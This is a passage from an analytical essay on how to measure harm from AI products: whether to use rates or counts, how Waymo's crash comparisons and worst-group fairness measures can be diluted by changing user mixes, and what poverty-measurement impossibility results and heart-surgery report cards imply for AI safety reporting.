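| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
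| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Adding Atlanta, the newest city, raises Waymo's overall rate from 0.668 to 0.672 and the human benchmark from 3.69 to 3.77. This makes Waymo's own record worse but improves its comparison with human drivers. Both effects are tiny because only 3% of the miles are in Atlanta.

Waymo's *From the road* (2026) argues that the company's safety record held up even though its operating environment had "changed substantially". In Atlanta, the evidence for this is good for injury and airbag crashes, where the reductions are statistically significant, but weak for serious-injury crashes. Waymo had none of these in its first 5.4 million miles there, but human drivers would have had only about 1.2 over the same distance. A driver no safer than average would have a 30% chance of having none.

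Waymo's comparison with human drivers is like for like at any one date, but the trend in its overall reduction in injury crashes may not be, because the mix of cities can change. San Francisco accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but more than half of the injury crashes that human drivers would have had, so it has the most weight in the overall figure. Waymo drove about 50 million miles between March and June 2026. If it drove the next 50 million entirely in San Francisco, the overall reduction would rise from 82% to 84%, and if it drove them all in Los Angeles, the reduction would fall to 80%. Neither change would mean that Waymo's cars had become safer or more dangerous in any city.

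Waymo's mix of cities is shifting. Phoenix supplied 37% of the miles Waymo had driven by March 2026, but only 23% of the miles it drove in the next three months. To measure its own progress, Waymo would have to hold each city's share of miles fixed as well.

An overall rate can also hide changes within cities. Waymo's overall rate was 0.28 airbag crashes per million miles in its data up to December 2025, and 0.29 six months later. Over those six months, the rate in Los Angeles rose from 0.21 to 0.28, while Austin's fell from 0.37 to 0.24. The latest rates are based on only about 19 crashes in Los Angeles and five in Austin, so chance may explain both changes.

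Motorways are a bigger challenge because Waymo's human benchmarks cover only ordinary streets, and people crash much less often on motorways. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues calculated human injury-crash rates on motorways in *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*. The rates were 0.7 per million miles in Phoenix and 2.4 in Atlanta, roughly a third of the street benchmarks in the table. Awan reports that the human fatal-crash rate across 50 US urban areas is 2.3 times as high on streets as on motorways.

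Suppose Waymo drove 100 million miles on Phoenix's streets at its current crash rate, and 50 million on motorways, where it crashed as often as people do. Its combined rate would be 0.61, which is 69% below the street benchmark of 1.95 and almost as good as its record on streets alone. But people driving the same mix of roads would have a rate of 1.53, so the true reduction would be 60%. Using the street benchmark for all the miles would hide the fact that Waymo was no safer than people on a third of them. Waymo says it plans to report the two kinds of road separately once it has driven enough on motorways.

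Growth can also lower a fleet's crash rate because of how crashes are counted. Suppose a Waymo car drives 100 miles and then hits a human-driven car, injuring one person. The rate is one injured person per 100 Waymo miles. If two Waymo cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, also injuring one person, the rate is one per 200 miles. As the fleet grows and its cars meet more often, the number of injured people per mile falls, even if each car crashes just as often. Waymo avoids this by counting crashed vehicles, so a collision between two of its cars counts twice.

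### When people move between groups

All methods that compare groups depend on the groups keeping the same definition. If the definitions change, the average risk can fall in every group even though nobody's risk changes. Statisticians call this the Will Rogers phenomenon, after the American comedian's joke that when the "Okies" left Oklahoma for California, they raised the average intelligence of both states.

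Suppose a developer classifies one user with a risk of 10 as vulnerable and three users with risks of 2, 2 and 6 as ordinary. The developer then reclassifies the user with a risk of 6 as vulnerable.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable users' risks | 10 | 10, 6 |
| Vulnerable average | 10 | 8 |
| Ordinary users' risks | 2, 2, 6 | 2, 2 |
| Ordinary average | 3.33 | 2 |
| Average for everyone | 5 | 5 |

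Both group averages fall, because the user who moved was riskier than the average ordinary user but less risky than the user already in the vulnerable group. The same effect occurs in cancer statistics. Better scans detect small spreads of cancer that were previously missed, so some patients are reclassified from an early stage to a late one. Average survival can then rise in both stages without any patient living longer.

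In this case, standardisation gives a worse answer than the ordinary average, which correctly stays at 5. With the old shares of a quarter and three-quarters, the standardised figure falls from 5 to 3.5, a 30% improvement that did not happen. Kitagawa's method gives a rate effect of −1.58 and a mix effect of +1.58. A developer could use these figures to claim that its product had become much safer for every type of user, and that only an influx of vulnerable people had kept the average level.

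An AI developer could easily cause this by retraining the system that decides which users are vulnerable. The remedy is to apply the new definition to the old data too. When Waymo began counting injuries of unknown severity in October 2024, it reviewed its earlier crashes, moved several into the injury category and published their case numbers. If a chatbot developer has already deleted the old conversations, it could run both versions of the classification system side by side for a while, or group users by something that can't change, such as the date they joined.

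## The view that the worst-affected groups should be measured

Even when the mix of users stays fixed, the average harm rate can fall while a small group's rate rises sharply. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's users are vulnerable and their harm rate doubles from 1% to 2%, while everyone else's falls from 0.13% to 0.10%. The average drops from 0.147% to 0.138%. Some people would therefore score a system by the harm rate of its worst-affected group, or by the gaps between groups.

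### Worst group or gap

The case for measuring the worst-affected group draws on Rawls, whose difference principle is to judge a society by how well it treats its least advantaged members. Computer scientists have borrowed the idea. *M²FGB* (2025), a paper on training fairer models, defines worst-group accuracy as a model's accuracy in the group where it is lowest. The equivalent for harm is the highest harm rate in any group.

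Gap measures are based on equality between groups. If group A has a harm rate of 1% and group B has 3%, the gap is 2 percentage points. Raising A's rate to 3% would close the gap without helping anyone in B. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2024) discusses this as the "leveling down" objection to valuing equality for its own sake. The worst-group rate avoids this problem because it stays at 3% when A's rate rises to match B's.

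The two measures can also move in opposite directions when every group becomes safer. If B's rate falls to 2.5% and A's to 0.2%, the worst-group rate improves but the gap widens to 2.3 points. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) reports a similar pattern in experiments, where improving a model for its worst-served group did not necessarily make the groups more equal.

### Adding a separate group

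Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 users each, and the chatbot then launches in a new country, adding a third group, C, of 1,000 users. The table shows how five measures change if C's harm rate is 1%, and if it is zero.

| Measure | A and B only | C joins at 1% | C joins at 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average harm rate | 2% | 1.67% | 1.33% |
| Worst-group rate | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Largest gap between groups | 2 points | 2 points | 3 points |
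| Average gap between pairs of groups | 2 points | 1.33 points | 2 points |
| Largest distance from the average | 1 point | 1.33 points | 1.67 points |

The average pairwise gap comes from *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP* (Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah, 2021), which sorts the bias measures in 146 papers into a few general types. When C joins at 1%, the gaps are 2 points between A and B, 2 between B and C, and zero between A and C, so the average is 1.33 points. Bias appears to have fallen by a third, although B's users are as badly off as before.

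Only the worst-group rate stays the same in both cases. The largest gap between groups rises when C's users are unharmed. Hassoun's axiom allows this increase, but population focus does not. A developer judged by its largest gap would therefore have a reason to exclude very safe users.

### Adding newcomers inside a group

Adding users can still lower the worst-group rate if the newcomers join the worst group and have a lower harm rate. Suppose B has 1,000 users, of whom 30 are harmed, and gains 1,000 more with a harm rate of 1%. B now has 40 harmed users out of 2,000, or 2%. The worst-group rate falls from 3% to 2% and the largest gap between groups falls from 2 percentage points to 1, even though ten more people are harmed and B's original users are no safer.

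Adding low-risk users can still dilute the worst-group rate, depending on how the developer draws the groups. Czarnowska and colleagues use the age groups young, adult and old in their experiments. If a chatbot developer did the same, adding many low-risk university students could lower the harm rate for young users and hide a problem among teenagers.

Grouping the people in B by the date they joined would show the 3% rate again. But if each group contained only one user, the worst-group rate would be 100% as soon as anyone was harmed.

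Hertweck and colleagues suggest looking at the worst-off 5% of individuals, so that a single outlier doesn't determine the result. Newcomers dilute this measure too, because 5% of a larger population is more people. If 1.2 million of 800 million users are harmed, they make up 3% of the worst-off 40 million. After 400 million unharmed users join, the worst-off 5% contains 60 million people, of whom 2% were harmed. As long as fewer than 5% of users are harmed, this measure is 20 times the ordinary harm rate. Measuring a fixed number of people, such as the worst-off million, would avoid the problem.

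### Generalised entropy

Other researchers measure inequality between individuals, which doesn't require any groups. Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, borrowed an index from economics called generalised entropy. They give each person a benefit score. For example, someone who deserves a loan and doesn't get one scores 0, someone who gets the decision they deserve scores 1, and someone who gets a loan undeservedly scores 2. If n people have benefits b₁ to bₙ with an average of μ, and α is a chosen exponent other than 0 or 1, the index is

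sum of [(bᵢ / μ)^α − 1] / [nα(α − 1)]

With an exponent of 2, the denominator is 2n. For two people with benefits of 0 and 2, the average is 1, the two terms are −1 and 3, and the index is 2/4, or 0.5. If two more people join and both get the decision they deserve, the average is still 1 and their terms are zero. The sum stays at 2 but the denominator doubles, so the index halves to 0.25, even though the person who deserved a loan still doesn't have one.

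Dilution is even clearer if a harmed user scores 0 and an unharmed user scores 1. With an exponent of 2, the index is then h / [2(1 − h)], where h is the harm rate. When harm is rare, this is almost exactly half the harm rate, so adding enough unharmed users to lower the rate from 0.15% to 0.10% also lowers the index by a third.

The index can be split into inequality within groups and inequality between them, but the between-group part depends on the groups' sizes. In an example from Speicher and colleagues, a system makes errors on 80% of people in group A and 60% in group B, and A makes up 70% of the population. The between-group index is 0.06. If B grew to 70% of the population, the between-group index would fall to 0.04, even though each group's error rate stayed the same. Dividing the population into finer groups never lowers the between-group part.

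One of Speicher and colleagues' axioms is replication invariance, which they call "population invariance". Later fairness researchers don't appear to question it. *Impacts of Individual Fairness on Group Fairness* (2022) and *Group fairness without demographics using social networks* (2023) both build on generalised entropy, which satisfies the axiom.

In *Fairness through Experimentation*, Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues (2020) explicitly defend the axiom. They argue that it is useful because "companies tend to grow", and growth alone shouldn't change measured inequality. They work at LinkedIn, where they used a related measure, the Atkinson index, to analyse thousands of experiments.

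But the axiom guarantees this only when the new users are an exact copy of the old ones. For two people with benefits of 0 and 2, the Atkinson index is 0.50 at a moderate setting (ε = 0.5), and it falls to 0.27 when two people with benefits of 1 join. This matters little for LinkedIn's experiments because they compare two versions of a feature over the same period, and growth should affect both versions alike. It would matter if a company used the index to show that its product was becoming fairer from year to year.

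### The same advice for different users

Some differences between groups don't show up in ordinary safety tests. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested whether advice that looks safe in general is also safe for vulnerable people. They wrote 48 questions about health and personal finance, based on the kinds of advice people seek on Reddit, and put them to three then leading models, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

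They also recruited people with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice to write profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. They kept three profiles per level for each of eight themes, or 72 in total. Another AI model, OpenAI's o3, then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once without a profile and once with each relevant profile. The chatbots did not receive the profiles in this experiment.

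| Model and topic | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, finance | 5.04 | 5.76 | 4.90 | 3.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, finance | 4.62 | 5.36 | 4.36 | 2.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, finance | 4.91 | 5.60 | 4.65 | 3.04 |
| GPT-5, health | 5.08 | 5.36 | 4.54 | 3.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, health | 4.98 | 5.12 | 4.01 | 2.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, health | 5.06 | 5.33 | 4.18 | 2.88 |

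For highly vulnerable users, ratings fell by about two points, from "safe" to "somewhat unsafe". One profile describes a 17-year-old girl who has recently regained weight after anorexia. When asked how to lose weight cheaply, a chatbot recommended eating less and stepping on the scales once or twice a week. That is ordinary advice for most adults, but it could trigger a relapse for her.

In a second experiment, the researchers added up to five facts about the user to each question. For highly vulnerable users, this reduced the difference between ratings with and without a profile from 1.7–1.9 points to 0.7–0.9 in finance, but the difference was still 1.3–1.4 in health.

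The size of these differences is uncertain. Kempermann and colleagues didn't check o3's ratings against those of human experts. Their instructions also allowed o3 to score highly vulnerable users one point lower than its other rules implied, and users with low vulnerability one point higher. If o3 always took a point off for high vulnerability, about half of the drop in the table comes from the instructions, though the other half would still be substantial.

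Adding low-vulnerability users can raise the average of these ratings too. If GPT-5 gave financial advice to equal numbers of people at each level of vulnerability and the low-vulnerability group then doubled in size, GPT-5's average rating would rise from 4.63 to 4.91, while its rating for highly vulnerable users would stay at 3.22.

### AI Harmonics

In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) propose an index of how unequally AI harms fall on different groups. They used 816 expert annotations of AI incidents, each recording the type of harm and who suffered it. They ranked nine groups by how serious they considered harm to each, from artists and content creators (1) to the general public (9). They stress that this ranking is only an illustration.

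For each type of harm, the index is the area under a curve that plots the groups' ranks against their cumulative share of incidents. Working out the area gives a simpler formula:

index = (average rank of the affected groups − 0.5) / number of groups

The results range from 0.51 for financial and business harms to 0.85 for political and economic harms. With nine groups, these correspond to average ranks of about 5.1 and 8.2.

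Unharmed users can't dilute this index, because it counts only incidents. But additional harm can lower it. If ten incidents all affect the general public, the index is 0.94. If ten more affect artists, the average rank falls from 9 to 5 and the index drops to 0.50, even though the number of incidents has doubled. The index is also a poor measure of inequality. If every incident affected artists, harm would be as concentrated as possible, but the index would be at its minimum of 0.06.

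The index for political and economic harms can also be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.86, depending on how the groups are ranked. Small changes in the ranking had little effect on which types of harm scored worst, so the index may help a regulator set priorities if people broadly agree on the ranking, but it can't show whether a product is becoming safer.

### Small groups and chance

The measured harm rate of the worst-affected group is sensitive to chance, especially if there are many small groups. Suppose a chatbot has 100 groups of 1,000 users, and the true harm rate is 1% in all of them. By luck alone, the highest measured rate would typically be almost 2%. If every group grew to 100,000 users, the highest rate would typically be about 1.08%. Growth would therefore make the worst group look much safer even if neither the mix of users nor anyone's risk had changed.

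Gap measures have the same weakness. In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) simulated a system that was equally accurate for 100 groups of 50 people. They measured the variance in accuracy between groups and calculated a 95% uncertainty interval in the usual way. In 1,000 simulations, the interval never included the true value of zero. After they corrected for chance, it included zero 99.7% of the time. In a real dataset about incomes, a model seemed to recognise high earners at clearly different rates across racial and age groups, but after the correction the results were consistent with no difference.

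Leaving out small groups would reduce the noise, but Lum and colleagues warn that this could further marginalise already marginalised people. Speicher and colleagues dropped racial groups that made up less than 1% of the same income dataset. A developer could instead combine several months of data for a small group, or publish its rate with a margin of error.

### Sensitive data

To calculate rates for vulnerable groups, a developer needs to know who belongs to them. The profiles in *Safe for Whom?* include health, debt, income, religion and ethnicity, which many people would not want to give a chatbot company. *Towards Harmless Rawlsian Fairness Regardless of Demographic Prior* (2024) notes that privacy concerns often make such information unavailable. Researchers have developed ways to train models without it, for example by improving the worst result for any group above a certain size.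 These methods may make a model safer, but the public can't use them to find out which groups it still harms.

Developers could also infer vulnerability from conversations, but they would miss people who don't reveal their problems. If those people tend to be at higher risk, the measured rate for the vulnerable group will be too low.

### How many people are harmed

A maximum also leaves out harm to everyone outside the worst group. If A has a million users and its harm rate rises from 1% to 2.9%, another 19,000 people are harmed, but the worst-group rate stays at B's 3%. *Pessimistic Evaluation* (2024) describes a similar problem in a competition between search systems, where 83% of entries tied when judged only by their worst result. It discusses leximin, a remedy that breaks ties by comparing the second-worst results, then the third-worst, and so on. Leximin would reflect the change in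 A, but it would still give absolute priority to B, however small B was.

Giving priority to the worst-affected group can leave more people harmed overall. Suppose B has 1,000 users and a harm rate of 3%, and A has 100 million users and a rate of 1%. Halving B's rate would spare 15 people, while cutting A's rate from 1% to 0.99% would spare 10,000. A developer judged only by its worst-affected group would choose to halve B's rate.

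## Why no single index satisfies both the rate view and the count view

Every measure described so far has a serious fault, and no formula can meet the main requirements of both the rate view and the count view. The economist S. Subramanian's overview, *Variable Populations and the Measurement of Poverty and Inequality*, proves the impossibility with only four people.

### A proof with four users

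The proof uses three axioms. Under replication invariance, two identical copies of a population must have the same measured harm as one. Under the no-mere-addition axiom, measured harm must not fall when an unharmed user joins. Subramanian calls the third axiom weak poverty growth. Applied to AI, it covers populations where all harmed users have suffered equally and at least one user is unharmed. If another user then joins and suffers just as badly, measured harm must rise.

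Imagine a chatbot that grows from two users to four. The severity of each harm is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Population | Harmed users | Unharmed users | Harm rate | Harm count | Average severity among the harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 50% | 1 | 0.8 |
| b | 1 | 2 | 33% | 1 | 0.8 |
| c | 2 | 2 | 50% | 2 | 0.8 |

Population c is two copies of a, so replication invariance requires

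M(c) = M(a)

Population c is also b plus one more harmed user, so weak poverty growth requires

M(b) < M(c)

Together these imply M(b) < M(a). But b adds one unharmed user to a, so the no-mere-addition axiom requires M(b) ≥ M(a). No measure can satisfy all three axioms. The proof also assumes that it doesn't matter which users are harmed.

The same thing happens with realistic numbers. Suppose a chatbot harms 1.2 million of its 800 million users, all to the same degree, and then launches in a second, identical market. The 798.8 million people there who will be unharmed join first, followed by the 1.2 million who will be harmed. The final population is two copies of the original, so by replication invariance measured harm must return to its starting value. The last 1.2 million arrivals must have raised it, so the unharmed arrivals before them must have lowered it.

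An index can satisfy any two of the axioms. The harm rate satisfies replication invariance and weak poverty growth, but falls from a to b. The harm count satisfies weak poverty growth and the no-mere-addition axiom, but doubles from a to c. The average severity among the harmed is the same in all three populations, so it violates only weak poverty growth. Few people would want to give up that axiom, because a developer could then harm any number of additional people without raising its measured harm. In practice, the choice is between replication invariance and the no-mere-addition axiom.

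### Other combinations that fail

Giving up replication invariance doesn't help if the index has a fixed worst value, as a safety score out of 100 does. Suppose every user has suffered the worst possible harm, so the index is at its worst value. An unharmed user joins, and under the no-mere-addition axiom the index can't improve. Then another user joins and suffers the worst possible harm, so the index must get worse, which is impossible because it is already at its worst value.

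Hassoun and Subramanian (2012) proved a companion result that doesn't involve adding victims. It replaces weak poverty growth with monotonicity, which requires measured poverty to fall when a poor person's income rises and nothing else changes. They showed that no measure can satisfy monotonicity, replication invariance and population focus together, even if Hassoun's weaker axiom replaces population focus. For AI, monotonicity would require measured harm to fall whenever an existing user suffers less, which is a very modest requirement. Subramanian (2016), in *Inequality, Poverty, Two Invariance Conditions, and a Product Rule*, notes that Sen considered monotonicity crucial and that economists have seldom challenged it.

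The opposite of Hassoun's axiom can also conflict with other requirements. Chakravarty and colleagues recount that Kundu and Smith found in 1983 that no poverty index can fall with each non-poor arrival, rise with each poor one, and satisfy Sen's transfer principle. Under that principle, poverty must rise when a poor person gives money to anyone richer, even if the gift lifts the recipient out of poverty.

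### Two different quantities

*Variable Populations and the Measurement of Poverty and Inequality* attributes the contradictions between rates and counts to confusing how poor a society is with how much poverty it contains. Hassoun separates these two quantities in comparing Swaziland with China. Replication invariance and a fixed maximum make sense for the first quantity, while population focus makes sense for the second.

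A rate and a count differ the way density and weight do. Two identical blocks of iron weigh twice as much as one but are no denser. Gluing foam to a block lowers its average density without making it lighter. This doesn't seem paradoxical, because density and weight have different names and different units. But people use "poverty" to mean either a rate or a count, and "safety" is ambiguous in the same way.

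The harm rate and the harm count are both coherent measures, and someone who knows which quantity they want can use the matching one. The proof therefore doesn't show that harm is impossible to measure.

### Whether unharmed users should count

The philosopher John Broome's constituency principle provides a general argument for ignoring unharmed users. Under this principle, once we have decided whose interests matter to a comparison, we should compare the alternatives only by how good they are for those people. In a comparison of poverty, those people are plausibly the poor. According to the International Poverty Centre's note, if non-poor newcomers also count and enough of them arrive, a government could claim to have almost eradicated poverty without having done anything for the poor.

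The constituency principle conflicts with the likelihood principle because the chance of meeting a poor person depends on how many other people there are. The harm rate satisfies the likelihood principle but violates the constituency principle, and the harm count does the reverse.

The constituency principle alone doesn't establish that the count is the right measure. The average severity of harm among those harmed also satisfies the principle, because it ignores everyone else, yet it gets worse when the least severely harmed recover. The choice of constituency is also debatable. Subramanian mentions another possibility, the people who exist in both situations being compared. For a chatbot, these would be the people who used it in both periods. Comparing their harm rates avoids the impossibility result because the comparison depends on who the users are. But it leaves out newcomers, so a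 chatbot could harm every one of them without affecting the figure.

Subramanian also argues that most economists' poverty measures are inconsistent, because they ignore how rich the non-poor are but not how many of them there are. In *The focus axiom and poverty* (2012), Subramanian argues that this makes the underlying idea of poverty incoherent, and that a measure should ignore both facts or neither. Multiplying Sen's index by the population gives a measure that ignores both. The economist Sudhir Anand's version of Sen's index uses both. It divides the average shortfall of the poor by the average income of the whole society, so it falls when the non-poor get richer. The AI equivalent would be a harm figure that fell when unharmed users found the chatbot more useful.

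It is inconsistent to ignore rich people's incomes because poverty is "a characteristic of the poor" but still count rich people, since their number is no more a characteristic of the poor than their incomes are. This objection is weaker against someone who starts from the likelihood principle, which gives a consistent reason to count rich people and ignore their incomes, though that reason has little to do with the condition of the poor.

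### Indices that combine the two

Several economists have tried to give both views some weight. Eduardo Arriaga did so in 1970 for urbanisation, which people usually measure by the share of a population that lives in cities. That share can hide the fact that England's cities are much larger than Hawaii's, so Arriaga multiplied it by the number of city dwellers. For q harmed users out of n, the same product is

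q × (q / n) = q² / n

If 1.2 million of 800 million users are harmed, the number harmed multiplied by the harm rate is 1,800. A random sample of 1.2 million users would include about that many harmed users.

Subramanian prefers a formula that multiplies the square root of the count by one plus the rate:

√q × (1 + q / n)

The square root is a compromise between replication invariance and replication scaling. Doubling a population by copying it leaves a replication-invariant index unchanged, doubles an index that scales with replication, and multiplies the square-root index by about 1.41 (√2). The table compares the four measures for a chatbot with 800 million users.

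| Measure | At the start | 200 million join, none harmed | 200 million join, 0.05% harmed | The population doubles by copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rate | 0.15% | 0.12% | 0.13% | 0.15% |
| Harm count | 1.2 million | 1.2 million | 1.3 million | 2.4 million |
| Arriaga's product | 1,800 | 1,440 | 1,690 | 3,600 |
| Subramanian's formula | 1,097.1 | 1,096.8 | 1,141.7 | 1,551.5 |

Arriaga's product falls by a fifth when the harmless newcomers arrive, as the harm rate does, but it doubles when every member of the population is duplicated, as the harm count does. Giving up replication invariance is therefore not enough to satisfy the no-mere-addition axiom.

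Subramanian's formula also falls when unharmed newcomers join, but only by 0.03%. Even an unlimited number of them couldn't lower it by more than 0.15%, because one plus the rate can't drop below one. The effect is this small because harm is rare. When the rate is 0.15%, one plus the rate is almost exactly one, so the index is practically the square root of the count and is a poor compromise between the two views. A small chatbot that harms 100 of its 10,000 users scores 10.1. The large one in the table scores more than a hundred times as much, even though using it is only about a seventh as risky. Subramanian designed the formula for poverty, where rates of 30% or 60% are common and can change the result substantially.

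Chakravarty and colleagues subtract instead of multiplying. Their indices have the form

T − αw(n)

where T is a total of the poverty gaps, weighted by severity, w(n) is a function that grows with the population, and α is a weight that the user chooses. If α is zero, only the total remains, and Hassoun's weighted total is one example. If α is positive, the index falls when harmless people join, because T stays the same and the subtracted term grows. A negative α would satisfy Hassoun's axiom, but every harmless newcomer would then make things look worse.

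One function they suggest for w(n) is the natural logarithm of 1 + n, which rises by 0.223 when the number of users grows from 800 million to one billion. For simplicity, suppose T is just the harm count. If 0.05% of the newcomers are harmed, T rises by 100,000. The index then rises if α is below about 448,000 and falls if α is above that. The choice of α therefore determines whether the chatbot appears to be doing more or less harm, and no evidence can tell us which value to choose.

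A weight that suits a large product can also be far too high for a small one. If α is 100,000, doubling the number of users lowers the index by about 69,000. That would offset a modest share of the affected users for ChatGPT, but nearly 700 times the number of harmed users for the small chatbot, which has 100.

The weights in a product are just as arbitrary. In the World Bank's figures for 1987 to 1998, the number of poor people rose and the poverty rate fell. Arriaga's product of the two rises by 3%, but multiplying by the rate a second time, to give it more weight, produces a 5% fall.

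No index that mixes the rate and the count can solve the problem. Suppose an index rises with the rate when the count is fixed, and with the count when the rate is fixed. Adding a harmless user lowers the rate without changing the count, so the index falls, which violates the no-mere-addition axiom. Copying the population raises the count without changing the rate, so the index rises and violates replication invariance.

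Subramanian and Mukherjee (2018), in *On Intermediate Headcount Indices of Poverty*, still see a strong case for such measures. Subramanian concedes that they share some of the faults of both rates and counts, but argues that combining the two moderates the extremes. That may be a reasonable defence when ranking many countries on a single scale. It is less persuasive when tracking one AI product, because a mixed index would make it harder to see whether the rate or the count had changed.

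### Ways out

The simplest way to avoid the conflict is to drop one of the axioms. Bossert and colleagues' total gives up replication invariance, but a weaker requirement, which Subramanian calls population consistency, preserves much of its appeal. Under this requirement, if one population has more poverty than another of the same size, copying both the same number of times must not reverse their order. For example, suppose two chatbots have a million users each, and the first harms 3,000 people while the second harms 2,000. After both populations double, the harm counts are 6,000 and 4,000, and the first chatbot still does more harm. The harm count satisfies this axiom, and so do Arriaga's product and Subramanian's formula. However, the axiom doesn't help compare AI systems with different numbers of users, which is where rates and counts disagree.

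One could also rank populations by one measure and use the other only to break ties. Hassoun considers ranking by the weighted total and breaking ties by the proportion of poor people, but thinks this at best reduces the tension. Mere addition of harmless newcomers leaves the harm count tied at 1.2 million, so breaking the tie by rate would make the change count as an improvement. Researchers following Chakravarty and colleagues consider it an advantage of mixed indices that they rank equal counts by their rates, but this ranking rewards dilution.

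Exact ties would be rare in practice. If a developer's harm count changed from 1,200,000 to 1,200,003, the rate would not affect the ranking, and the rule would amount to using the count alone. Likewise, ranking by the rate first would amount to using the rate alone.

A developer could also publish both the rate and the count without combining them. *Variable Populations and the Measurement of Poverty and Inequality* suggests that this may always be best in empirical work on how common poverty is, though it notes that few researchers do it. Publishing both also limits the temptation, described by Basu and Subramanian (2019), to choose measures that make the world look better than it is. A company that always reports both can't switch to the rate when it gains users and back to the count when it loses them.

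Using both the rate and the count avoids the impossibility result because the two numbers together don't always produce a ranking. Suppose a reader says harm has fallen only if both numbers have fallen, and risen only if both have risen. In the four-user example, c is worse than b because both numbers are higher. But b is not better than a, because their counts are the same, and c is not worse than a, because their rates are the same. The reader no longer has to treat a and c as equally bad, so the contradiction disappears.

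This rule is often inconclusive. If a developer halves its harm rate while its user base triples, the count rises by half, and the reader can conclude only that each user is safer on average and more people are harmed. That is accurate, but a regulator who has to decide whether the developer met a target would need to have chosen either the rate or the count in advance.

### What carries over from poverty to AI

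The proof requires only a line between harmed and unharmed users and some victims who have suffered equally. Neither condition is specific to income, so the proof applies to chatbots and other AI products as much as to countries.

A threshold for harm is much harder to set for AI than a poverty line is for income. Bossert and colleagues assume a fixed poverty line, and they can point to the World Bank's international line and the official lines of the United States and Canada. Nobody has agreed on a comparable threshold for harm from a chatbot, and the choice of threshold can determine whether a new user counts as a mere addition.

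Suppose a system has 800 million users, of whom 1.2 million have suffered grave harm and another 8 million mild harm. Then 200 million people join, and 4 million of them suffer mild harm but none suffer grave harm.

| What counts as harm | Harm count before | Harm count after | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grave harm only | 1.2 million | 1.2 million | 0.15% | 0.12% |
| Grave or mild harm | 9.2 million | 13.2 million | 1.15% | 1.32% |

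This is mere addition under the strict threshold, and the rate falls by a fifth. Under the looser threshold, the new users are more likely to be harmed than the existing users, so both the rate and the count rise.

If the threshold for harm depends on other users, newcomers can also change which existing users count as harmed. Poverty measures in the European Union typically use a line set at 60% of a country's median income, so rich newcomers can raise the line and make existing residents count as poor. A developer might define unhealthy use of a chatbot as more than five times the median number of hours. If many light users joined, the median would drop, and some existing users would cross the threshold without changing their habits. An influx of heavy users could have the opposite effect, so that some existing users would stop counting as harmed.

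Subramanian suggests that one could drop the poverty line and treat everyone as more or less poor. The focus axioms and Hassoun's axiom would then never apply, because no one would be non-poor, but an average can still fall when better-off people join. Sterck's average poorness, for example, uses no line and is the average number of days people need to earn a reference income. If the reference is ten dollars, someone who earns two dollars a day needs five days and someone who earns a hundred needs a tenth of a day, so their average is 2.55 days. When another person who earns a hundred dollars a day joins, the average falls to 1.73 days, although the person who earns two dollars a day still needs five.

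Adding up the scores instead would create the opposite problem. If every user had a harm score between 0 and 1, and 200 million newcomers each scored 0.001, the newcomers would add 200,000 to the total, as much as 200,000 people suffering the worst possible harm. A total therefore needs some threshold below which harms don't count, even if people disagree about where to put it.

AI products can also harm people who don't use them, such as a pedestrian hit by a robotaxi or someone defrauded with messages that a chatbot wrote. A country's poor are part of its population, so the poverty rate is the probability that a randomly chosen member of that population is poor. Dividing the number of a chatbot's victims by its number of users would not give anyone's probability of being harmed if some of the victims have never used it. A harm count can include these people, but a rate would need a different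 denominator, such as everyone the product could affect.

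## What a safety report should contain

In December 1990, New York State began publishing each hospital's death rate for heart bypass surgery, and in 1992 it added a rate for each surgeon. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. A hospital could lower its rate by operating better or by operating on healthier people. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) found that these report cards shifted surgery towards healthier patients, and that sicker patients had worse outcomes.

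Organisations judged by an average may therefore change whom they serve to improve it. A safety report for an AI product should be hard to misread and hard to improve just by changing who uses the product.

### Report cards for heart surgeons

Dranove and colleagues used 1987 to 1994 records from Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people. The records covered about 1.8 million heart attack patients and nearly a million bypass patients. They compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania after the report cards with changes in other states over the same years. They measured how ill patients already were by the cost of each patient's hospital care in the year before admission.

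Between 1990 and 1994, this earlier cost fell by 7% among bypass patients in the two states, from $4,850 to $4,511. It fell by less than 2% in three neighbouring states and stayed level in the rest of the country. Among heart attack patients, it rose by about 9% everywhere. Surgeons in the two states were therefore operating on healthier patients, even though the people at risk were not getting healthier.

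Bypass surgery is usually planned, so a surgeon can decline a risky case. A heart attack is an emergency, and hospitals can't easily turn the patient away. The study relies on this difference to use heart attack patients as a stand-in for everyone who might need a bypass, whether or not they get one.

| Patients | Outcome within a year | Estimated effect of the report cards |
|---|---|---|
| Had a bypass | Death | Down 1.0 to 1.2 percentage points |
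| Had a heart attack | Death | Up 0.45 points (borderline significance) |
| Had a heart attack and were in hospital the year before | Return to hospital with heart failure | Up about 2 points |
| Had a heart attack and were in hospital the year before | Another heart attack | Up about 0.4 points |

About 11% of bypass patients died within a year in 1994, so their death rate, the kind of figure that was published, fell by roughly a tenth. Meanwhile, outcomes got worse across everyone who might have needed the operation. Heart attack patients became slightly more likely to have a bypass, but all the extra operations went to those who had been healthier beforehand. Sicker patients also had fewer angioplasties, an alternative procedure that opens blocked arteries.

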